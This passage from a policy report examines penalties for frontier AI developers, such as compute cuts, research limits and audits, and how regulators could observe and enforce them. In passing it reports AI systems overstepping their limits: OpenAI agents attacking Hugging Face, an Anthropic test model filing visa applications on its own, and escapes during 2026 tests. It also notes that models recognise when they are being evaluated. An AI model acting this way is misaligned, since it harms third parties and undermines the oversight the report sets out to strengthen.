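A player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development had about a 65% chance if the rival had just chosen it. Each step of progress by which the player trailed had a smaller effect, with one step raising the same 50% chance to about 57%. This second effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the researchers excluded the player's first move (p = 0.113).

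The estimate also applies only where both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. Among players who had just cut corners against a safe rival, the combined coefficients imply that trailing players were slightly less likely to cut corners again. Averaged over all situations, race position had no clear effect. A company that a regulator has just penalised is more like the player who cut corners than the careful one, so despite its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* is weak evidence that penalties provoke more corner-cutting.

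Nobody in the experiment received a penalty. Players fell behind through their own choices and their rivals', and the researchers warn against treating the associations as causal. A better test would be to slow some players at random and observe what they do next.

People in the 10% risk group chose unsafe development more often than those in the 60% and 90% groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion both indicate that higher risk reduced unsafe choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people did not behave as originally predicted.

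In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Fernández Domingos, Han and others repeated the game with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, seven models chose unsafe development between 17% and 83% of the time, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often when it was last (33%) than when it led (20%). When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the model chose it more often when it led (63%) than when it was last (50%). In a separate check, another small model recalled the rules almost perfectly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. These results are exploratory and are poor evidence of how a company's managers would react.

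### The calls to slow down

If removing compute has uncertain effects on safety, a regulator could let a developer keep its chips but control how it uses them. That idea gained attention during the 2026 debate over slowing frontier development. Anthropic raised the possibility of slowing or suspending development in early June, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a petition asking the US government to help set the pace of development. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

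On 12 September Amodei also called for a slowdown, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out. First, outside evaluators would get permanent, employee-like access to each company. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

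Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, one of the rivals who backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, said the details still needed work. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* noted that competition authorities might not allow companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need government support. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the concerns, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

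Amodei wanted companies to use "an extra year or two" to improve alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He did not want them to stop training models. Such a slowdown reduces risk only if developers spend the time on safety, so it matters what they do with the compute that capability research no longer uses.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, proposes minimum shares for how developers use their compute in *How to pace the US frontier*. Developers would have to spend, for example, at least 70% on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check the shares. The group would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if a company secretly spent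 all of it on capability research, and raise it as the system improved.

To make that kind of cheating less attractive, the group would require companies to publish the code and results of the work they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its rivals. However, a company may not want to use its best methods in experiments it has to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to its real systems. Companies could also avoid the customer minimum by paying an outside firm to use their models to generate training data, so the group would ban them from buying such data or training on customers' conversations.

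The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, suggests a narrower rule. Once automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move resources from dangerous activities to safety research or serving customers.

Both proposals would apply the same rule to careful and careless companies, so neither is a penalty. But a regulator could use minimum shares as a penalty by raising them for a developer that had broken a safety rule. The developer would keep its chips and customers but fall behind competitors in developing new models. Its revenue might even rise in the short run, because frontier developers have had more demand than they could serve. The penalty would deter a company trying to build the next model first, but would have little effect on one that cared mainly about this year's profits.

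The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in applying compute rules equally, because a government then can't use them to punish a company it dislikes. A penalty lacks that protection. The group also acknowledges that a fixed share of compute provides most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, when the time is least valuable. A penalty would have the same weakness.

### Who should pay for the safety research?

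Extra compute for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates which option harms customers less for the same reduction in risk. It models one developer from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months, and research speed follows the square-root rule used earlier.

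Gan assumes a 75% risk of losing control of AI at full speed, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and also tries 25%. Neither figure is a measurement. A regulator can take away customer services worth up to 11.5% of what customers would have received during the 18 months and delay progress by at most a year.

If customers pay for all the extra safety research, its share can be held constant at about 15% instead of 5%. Doing more of the research early works better, because what researchers learn early protects every later model. The best schedule cuts a 75% risk to 51%, or a 25% risk to 14%. Rules that also slow capability research lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

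Taking compute from capability research is sometimes better than taking it from customers. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a unit of compute taken from capability research reduces danger about 25% more than one taken from customers. But slowing research also delays its end, when its compute would become available to customers. In Gan's main case, the compute should come from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute after capability research ends; otherwise, some should come from capability research too. The answer also changes for a developer that spends nearly two-thirds of its compute on capability research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers, which by this calculation makes capability research the better source.

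These results depend on safety research being productive. If safety research achieved only a tenth as much as Gan assumes, taking compute from capability research would reduce danger less than taking it from customers, because slower progress means people are exposed for more months to systems that nobody has learned to control.

The developer in Gan's model has no goals of its own. It follows the regulator's plan, and the regulator can see how it uses every chip. The model therefore doesn't cover deterrence, which is a separate reason to take the compute from capability research, since that sets the developer back in the race.

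### Protecting safety research from a cut

Gan's full-speed shares show how much depends on who chooses where a cut falls. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and a regulator takes away 10:

| Where the cut falls | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Research speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 45 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 5% slower |
| On safety first, then customers | 50 | 0 | 40 | Unchanged |
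| On capability research only | 40 | 5 | 45 | 11% slower |

A developer free to choose which research to cut could absorb a loss of compute by ending its safety research altogether, and lose no speed. If the regulator required the cut to come from capability research, it would slow the developer twice as much as an even cut of the same size. In the race model with a 50% speed advantage, an offender had to lose 56% of its research compute before safe rivals could overtake it. That would require taking 56% of all the developer's chips in an even cut, but only 28% in a cut to capability research.

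The regulator could move the 10 units to safety research instead of leaving them idle. Gan's formulas imply that safety knowledge would then grow about 37% faster. The developer would be only 1.3 months behind at the end of the 18-month period, because its total compute keeps growing. Even halving its capability research for the whole period would delay it by only 4.1 months. Redirecting a tenth of a developer's compute would therefore advance safety more than it would deter the developer.

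The rule should protect a fixed quantity of safety compute, because a percentage would shrink with the developer's total. Basing that quantity on the developer's own past use would favour those that had devoted the least compute to safety. Gan reports that safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of 2026, and that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI. A common minimum for all frontier developers would avoid rewarding past neglect. The AI Futures Project would also let an offender meet its obligation by donating compute to outside safety researchers, which would make it harder to disguise capability research as safety work.

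A minimum share controls how much compute goes into safety research, but not the safety that results. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, notes that fixed shares determine when new capabilities arrive and let the risk vary with how productive safety research turns out to be. A developer could spend its full share on unhelpful experiments. It could also skip a dangerous-capability test before a release, a breach that saves very little compute. Penalties that redirect compute would still need separate rules requiring the tests.

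## What can a regulator observe?

A regulator can estimate how much compute a frontier developer has without the developer's help, and can get a precise figure from the companies that rent it out. Finding out what the developer does with that compute is harder, because safety research and capability research run on the same chips. Showing that a developer skipped safety work is hardest, because the regulator must prove that something did not happen inside the company. A regulator needs good evidence both to establish a breach and later to check that the offender is complying with the penalty.

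### Why compute is visible

Sastry and colleagues explain that compute is the easiest input to observe and to take away. A large cluster is detectable because it needs a big building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. They calculate that 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts (MW), not counting cooling, and a site that size needs permits. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, for example by unplugging it. Algorithms lack this property, as the US government found when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

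An inspector can measure a company's compute by counting its chips and looking up how fast they are, whereas nobody has a reliable measure of how good its researchers are. The supply chain is also concentrated. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. A regulator could therefore compare what buyers declare with what a few manufacturers have sold.

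Sastry and colleagues also describe the limits. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, though in 2024 nobody had shown that this would work for an AI supercomputer. And finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models run in it.

### Counting chips from satellite images

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, finds data centres and estimates their power use without any legal powers. Its *Methodology* explains that staff search news reports, permits and satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and their fans, because the heat a site can remove indicates how much electricity its computers use. At a Google site in Omaha they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5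 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

Analysts estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing the computers' power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking. The result depends heavily on the type of chip. With the power figures that Epoch AI uses, a site with 100 MW for its computers could hold about 69,000 H100s, or about 48,000 of the newer GB200 generation with the computing power of 121,000 H100s. Epoch AI usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time.

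It estimates that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Some of its mistakes have been larger. Its staff once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. On 3 December 2026 its database covered about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Many smaller data centres are missing, and some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

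A regulator with legal powers would ask for invoices and electricity bills instead of estimating compute by counting cooling fans. Outside estimates would still be useful for checking those records. The estimates could show that a developer had left a whole campus out of its declaration, but they would not detect a few thousand missing chips.

### Who uses the chips?

Satellite images can show a data centre but not which companies use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. How much of a site each tenant uses is often secret. But Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator with access to the rental records of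 these companies and a few smaller ones would know most of what it needed about OpenAI and Anthropic.

Without those records, the uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, in numbers of H100 chips with the same computing power:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
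| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The interval around the estimate of OpenAI's compute runs from 28% below the median to 25% above it, which is too wide for an outsider to confirm a 10% compute cut. The estimates also go out of date quickly, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had only 209,000 H100s at the end of 2024. A regulator that took 10% off a year-old figure would have to decide whether to count growth since then.

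Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows how much the evidence differs between companies. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gave a similar result, 1.64 million H100s. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year, perhaps because its capacity grew fastest towards the end of the year or because its chips are cheaper. A researcher can reasonably use a rival's memo as evidence, but a court would be unlikely to accept it as the basis for a penalty.

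The regulator would also have to define what counts as a developer's compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Anthropic pays for the compute used. Microsoft paid for the compute when it sold access to OpenAI's models in 2025. Epoch AI follows each company's accounting when deciding whose compute to count, and says this choice may change its estimates by 10–25%, at least as much as a 10% cut would remove. If the definition left out compute that partners pay for, a penalised developer could move customers to a partner's service and keep more of its own chips for research.

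### Company filings and reporting duties

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose a lot about their compute. SpaceX's IPO filing showed that Anthropic pays it $1.25 billion a month for compute under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Filings are more trustworthy than press statements because chief executives of listed American companies must personally certify their financial reports and can face criminal penalties for false ones. However, filings give amounts in dollars, so a regulator would have to estimate the number of chips from their price. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for 2024, between $1.50 and $2.50 an hour for an H100, the SpaceX contract would pay for 0.7 to 1.1 million chips.

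An executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about very large training runs and about the location and total computing power of their largest clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires providers to document the compute used to train a model, though not how much compute they hold in total. The Commission could ask for the total through the information requests it began sending in August 2026. New York has opened a portal where frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so the state will at least have a list of the companies it regulates.

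Reporting compute would add little work, because developers and the companies they rent it from already keep the figures for billing. A regulator could also easily prove that a declaration was false by comparing it with the rental company's records.

### What are the chips doing?

A cloud company knows who its customers are, how many chips they rent and how the machines behave. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines whether such information could reveal forbidden research. The paper assumes an international agreement to halt development of superintelligent AI, a more demanding setting than a domestic penalty, and lists 28 ways to check compliance. One is to train software to classify what chips are doing from their power draw and memory use. Cloud providers already offer similar tools for detecting secret cryptocurrency mining on their machines.

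Such software may be able to distinguish training a model from running one, but that distinction matters less than it used to because developers now run models as part of making new ones. They run models to generate training data, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses much of its computing time to run the model and produce attempts. Developers also run models when they use AI agents for research. A regulator that saw 70% of a company's chips running models could not conclude that all of those chips were serving customers. To find out how many were, it would need to compare the chips' activity with customers' bills.

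Separating safety research from capability research is harder still. Training a small model to see whether it learns to deceive people and training one to see whether it reasons better put similar loads on the chips. They differ in purpose, and some work serves both purposes. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer and also easier to sell. Scher expects that most realistic definitions of forbidden research would be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity.

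Alternatively, a regulator could inspect the research itself. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and give human inspectors only its findings on compliance, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would need to know that nobody had manipulated the system and that it had received all the code. Companies could also register their research plans in advance. Registration wouldn't stop a determined cheat, but a company that ran an unregistered experiment would find it hard to claim that it had misunderstood the rule.

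Almost any monitoring system will miss small experiments. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI had about 220,000 times that much compute at the end of 2025. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers have to test them at scale, where inspectors could check the code for new methods. A developer under a research limit could therefore hide early experiments more easily than it could benefit from them.

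How much the hidden experiments matter depends on whether compute or ideas limit AI research, and Scher notes that this is not publicly established. If compute is the main limit, a developer gains little from a few hidden chips, and limiting its research compute will hurt. If good ideas are the main limit, hidden experiments could matter a lot, but a compute cut would be a weak penalty even without them.

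### What training thresholds miss

Governments, including the EU and California, often decide which developers to regulate by the number of calculations used to train a model. That number mostly reflects the final training run and the refinements that follow it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, including about $500 million on the final runs. The rest paid for experiments, generated data and models that it never released.

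These shares may understate the final runs a little, because companies use their chips more efficiently in a final run than in experiments. The figures cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. A penalty that forbids an offender from starting any training run above a threshold would leave most of its research unaffected. The offender could spend the suspension on experiments and start its next large run with better methods. A training threshold also misses computation done after training, when developers can improve a model's answers by running many copies at once and choosing the best result.

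Thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies to monitor, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend, but much less useful for measuring how fast a company is progressing.

### How would anyone know that safety work did not happen?

When a developer claims that its model passed a test for helping people make biological weapons, the regulator may want to know whether anyone ran the test, whether the test was good enough, and whether the safeguards that followed were strong enough. Only the first question has a plain factual answer. Running a test leaves traces, such as transcripts, computer logs and staff hours. If the law requires developers to file these records before they release a model, the regulator can detect a skipped test from the missing file. Scher describes a stronger version in which companies keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code, so that they can't rewrite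 its history later.

Judging whether the test was any good takes expertise and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information, as accountants do with financial statements. Auditors would interview staff and see the inner workings of models, training processes, records of decisions and how the company divides its compute. They would examine the whole company instead of one product, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it.

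Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's word, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audits are therefore better at present at finding carelessness than fraud, and a company that has deliberately hidden a breach is the hardest case for a regulator. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models or insure against their failures and might gain from compulsory audits, but their admission that the best audits don't yet exist runs against that interest.

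A company that pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, so Brundage and colleagues want rules against this and a body that audits the auditors. An audit can also go out of date within days as a company changes its systems. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A yearly audit might establish whether a company has a working safety team, but could easily miss a hurried release between audits.

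Outside evaluators can also test the model directly. If they find a dangerous ability that the developer's own report missed, that is good evidence that something went wrong. A clean result proves less, since models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and nobody can establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Scher suggests also using such tests to look for improvements that a company's declared research cannot explain. A regulator could run these tests on a company's models while a penalty limits its capability research. Unexpectedly fast progress would justify a closer inspection but wouldn't prove a breach, because researchers can't yet predict well how much a given amount of work will improve a model.

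### Incident reports

Incidents can expose neglect that an audit would miss, if the regulator hears about them. The United States has no general duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, published in September 2026. Listed companies must report a cyberattack within four business days if it matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in its own tests may have no clear obligation to tell the public. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York soon will too. California also requires large developers to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

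Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public website in August, and another in May. The department processed none of them. Officials learned of this from the developer, and a less forthcoming company might have kept quiet. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in October 2026, has called reporting and fixing such incidents a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to companies that stayed silent.

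A harsh penalty can make this problem worse. Suppose a developer that reports an incident receives a penalty worth $F_r$, while one that hides it has a probability $q$ of discovery and then receives $F_h$. Reporting is the cheaper choice only if

$$F_r < q F_h.$$

If one hidden incident in five comes to light, the penalty for a hidden incident has to be more than five times the penalty for a reported one to deter concealment. If a reported incident led to a 10% compute cut, a concealed one would need a cut of more than 50%. It may be wiser to impose no resource-based penalty on a company that reports promptly, unless the report shows that the company broke a clear rule.

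### Whistleblowers and inspectors

Employees can see things that auditors and outside testers can't. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising ways to find secret projects. Whistleblowers are at least as promising in an ordinary company, because many colleagues see the work. California and Connecticut protect employees who raise concerns about AI risks.

Whistleblower protection alone may not persuade someone to report if they expect to lose their career. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. That model fits fines much better than compute cuts, which raise no money. A regulator that used compute cuts and wanted to reward whistleblowers would have to add a fine or pay the rewards from public funds.

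Scher also proposes that several employees from different parts of a company regularly sign a statement that no forbidden work is taking place. This costs little and would not stop a skilled and determined cheat, but it would make more people personally responsible if the statement were a lie. Permanent inspectors would go further, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time at every American nuclear plant since 1978.

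Both methods depend on people knowing what goes on, and AI agents now do a growing share of the research. Fewer employees may understand all of it, and an agent may not report its employer. However, intensive monitoring of AI agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that developers tell the government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

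### Hidden models and the temptation to race

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, so rivals and regulators learn about progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, shows why the delay matters. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability $A$ is the sum of its progress so far. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$, which is less than 1. While the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level of safety knowledge, there is no danger. Once it is above that level, a disaster may strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm $i$ with rival $j$ earns

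$$\pi_i = e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much its own progress raises its profit and $\beta$ how much its rival's progress lowers it. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms profit if they advance together.

The firms are pacing when both advance at speed $g$ and so never get ahead of safety. In the simplest version, the disaster rate is a constant $\lambda$ whenever they are ahead. With a discount rate of $r$ on future profits, the values of pacing for ever and of racing for ever from a level start, relative to current profit, are

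$$P = \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}.$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if $\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Below that rate, the firms race even if each can see everything the other does. If $\lambda$ is at least $(1-g)\alpha$, the danger is so great that a firm will pace even if it can't see its rival's progress. Between the two values, pacing lasts only because each firm expects its rival to start racing if it cheats.

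Visibility matters in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that new capabilities become public, and start to affect profits and risk, only after a lag of $L$. A firm can then race for that long before its rival notices. By that time it has a lead of $(1-g)L$, and its rival can never close the gap because both now develop at full speed. With a constant disaster rate, their expression for the value of cheating simplifies to

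$$B(L) = \frac{1}{a} - e^{-aL}\left(\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{b}\right),$$

where $a = r - \alpha + \beta g + \lambda$ and $b = r - \alpha + \beta + \lambda$. With no lag, cheating is worth exactly as much as an open race. Its value rises with $L$, and pacing breaks down once it exceeds $P$.

To illustrate, suppose a year of full-speed development multiplies a firm's profit by 2.7 ($\alpha = 1$), while a year of its rival's cuts it by 55% ($\beta = 0.8$). Safety advances half as fast as capabilities can, and the firms discount future profits by 30% a year. The longest lag at which pacing survives depends on the danger:

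| Disaster rate per year when ahead of safety | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 7 months |
| 0.20 | 14 months |
| 0.25 | 22 months |
| 0.50 or more | Any |

At a rate of 0.15, which means a 14% chance of disaster in a year, a firm that hid its cheating for seven months would be 3.6 months of development ahead, and its profits would be about 27% higher than in a level race. The numbers are invented, but throughout the middle range, firms that believe racing is less dangerous have to be able to see each other's progress sooner.

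Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from letting outsiders track their unreleased models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, could do this from inside a company with the kind of access that Anthropic has promised. Tracking doesn't guarantee restraint, because both firms will race if each expects the other to, whatever the lag. The model has no regulator, but a penalty would make cheating less valuable, so pacing could survive a longer lag.

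The escapes during tests in 2026 showed that unreleased AI systems can be dangerous, contrary to the model's assumption. If internal systems carry risk from the start, a cheating firm faces the danger before it earns anything from cheating, which makes cheating less attractive. But a disaster could then happen before anyone outside the firm knew it had cheated.

### Which penalties rest on visible facts?

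Some penalties are much easier to supervise than others once a regulator has imposed them:

| Penalty | What the regulator has to check | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Market closure | Whether the model is still on sale | Anyone can try to buy it |
| Suspension of a release licence | Whether the company has released the model | Public, except for internal use |
| Cut in total compute | How many chips the company uses | Records from a few landlords and chip suppliers |
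| Limit on capability research | The purpose of the company's experiments | Code, research plans and inspectors' judgment |

A limit on capability research slows an offender most per chip lost, and it is also the easiest penalty to evade. A cut in total compute is less targeted, but the regulator can verify it from records that other companies keep and have little reason to falsify. A data-centre landlord might be tempted to falsify them to protect a large contract, so the law would have to penalise false records too.

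Whatever the penalty, whether a company has committed a breach may be a matter of fact or of opinion. A regulator can prove that a company failed to register, missed a reporting deadline, released a model without permission, understated its compute or filed no test records. But competent people disagree about whether a test was thorough, whether safeguards were adequate and whether a model was too dangerous to release. The June 2026 order against Anthropic depended on a question of this second kind, and there was no published standard to settle it.

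Contested judgments weaken deterrence because they lead to penalties for careful developers too, which narrows the gap between a careless developer's chance of a penalty and a careful one's. Suppose a rule about filing test records catches 30% of careless developers and wrongly penalises 1% of careful ones, a gap of 29 percentage points. Officials who judge whether safeguards are adequate might catch 50% of careless developers but also penalise 25% of careful ones, a gap of 25 points. The records rule would deter slightly better, although it catches far fewer careless developers, and it would do much less damage to careful ones.

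Developers would adapt to a rule about records, and some would run poor tests and keep good records of them. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that audits could turn into box-ticking. A regulator could respond by reserving severe resource-based penalties for provable breaches, and by treating a company that can't produce its test records as not having run the test. If experts doubt that a test was good enough, the regulator could delay the release until the developer runs a better one. Delay would still hurt a careful developer, but the developer could end it, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone cut corners.

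## Can a compute cut be enforced?

Most of the companies whose records would show how much compute a developer uses could also withdraw it. Within days of an order, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave could probably cut off much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Developers that own their data centres would be harder to control, and chips that stop working without a regulator's permission are probably at least five years from wide use. Frontier developers add compute so quickly that a badly defined cut can lose its effect within months, even if every supplier obeys it.

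### Refusing to sell chips

Chipmakers could stop supplying an offender on the day a regulator told them to. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, already keeps a "no sell" list, and in 2018 the US government denied American parts to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. The offender would keep the chips it already has, so cutting off supply works only by stopping its computing power from growing.

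A six-month freeze on new compute is a severe penalty in a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI's median estimates for Anthropic imply that its compute doubled about every 4.8 months during 2025. A company growing at that pace would end the freeze with 42% of the compute it had planned to have by then.

A compute cut would be difficult to enforce because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. If Nvidia stopped selling to Anthropic but kept selling to the companies Anthropic rents from, little would change. US export controls had a similar gap for three years. A rule from October 2023 barred companies from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not make clear whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Chinese companies rented computing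 power, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of America's best AI chips. An order against a domestic developer would have to cover chips that anyone buys for its use.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

Cutting off rented compute needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of controlling compute into four levels of readiness. Suspending a cloud customer's account and allocating the customer fewer chips are both in the highest level, currently deployable, because cloud companies already do them.

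A partial cut takes more organisation. If a developer rents from four cloud companies and the regulator wants to take away 30% of its compute, each company needs an allowance, and someone has to add up the totals often enough to notice if the developer offsets a cut at one company by renting more from another. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim that would help. Each cloud company would count the chip-hours a customer uses and issue a warning when the count reached a set fraction of the limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

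A customer that one compute provider turns away can go to another, perhaps in another country. It can also split a large job between providers to avoid detection. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (learned numbers) across continents over ordinary internet connections, although it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training. These tactics work better for an obscure customer than a famous one. OpenAI could hardly rent several hundred thousand chips under another name without many people finding out. It might more plausibly pay a partner to run experiments for it, so the order should cover that work too.

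Cloud providers would lose money by obeying an order to cut a developer's compute, but their incentives to enforce it would vary. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it through Google DeepMind, so it might readily enforce a cut against Anthropic. A smaller provider that depends on one developer's contract would have the opposite incentive. Export law offers a model for penalties. A civil penalty can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq (2026), and serious offenders can lose their export privileges. If a law on compute cuts also allowed penalties of twice the value of the violation, a provider that ignored an order for one month on a contract like Anthropic's with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, could owe $2.5 billion.

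The law would also have to settle who pays for rented computing capacity that the offender may no longer use. If the offender still owes the rent, it effectively pays a large fine on top of the cut. If it doesn't, the owner of the capacity bears the loss until it finds another customer, which shouldn't take long while chips are scarce.

### Data centres that developers own

Google and Meta own data centres and develop frontier models in them, so no outside provider can cut off that compute. A regulator would have to send people to count chips, switch some off and check that they stay off. Ansari rates on-site inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Locks, cameras and tamper-evident seals could cover the time between visits. A first inspection might take days or weeks, depending on how many sites the company has and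 whether it goes to court.

A bigger problem is that these companies have other uses for their chips. Google also runs search, advertising and a cloud business. If a regulator took 10% of Google DeepMind's compute, Google could replace it with compute from those businesses unless the order forbade this. If the order covered all of Google's chips, the cut would fall partly on cloud customers, some of which are rival AI developers. A limit on the compute used for capability research would avoid both problems, but inspectors would then have to judge what each experiment is for.

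### Permits and electricity

Local authorities, state regulators and grid operators could refuse an offender permission to build a data centre or connect it to the grid. Like a ban on chip sales, this would affect only growth, and it would have no effect until the new site was due to open. The offender could also avoid it by renting space in a building that already had its permits.

US federal agencies now have less room to use permits this way. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a law that speeds up approval of infrastructure projects. It limits the federal government's power to revoke permits that previous administrations granted (Greenberg Traurig, *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill*, 2026). It also lets applicants sue if they believe discriminatory policies are delaying them. A developer that lost a federal permit because of its safety record might try to sue under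 the second provision, although no court has yet interpreted it.

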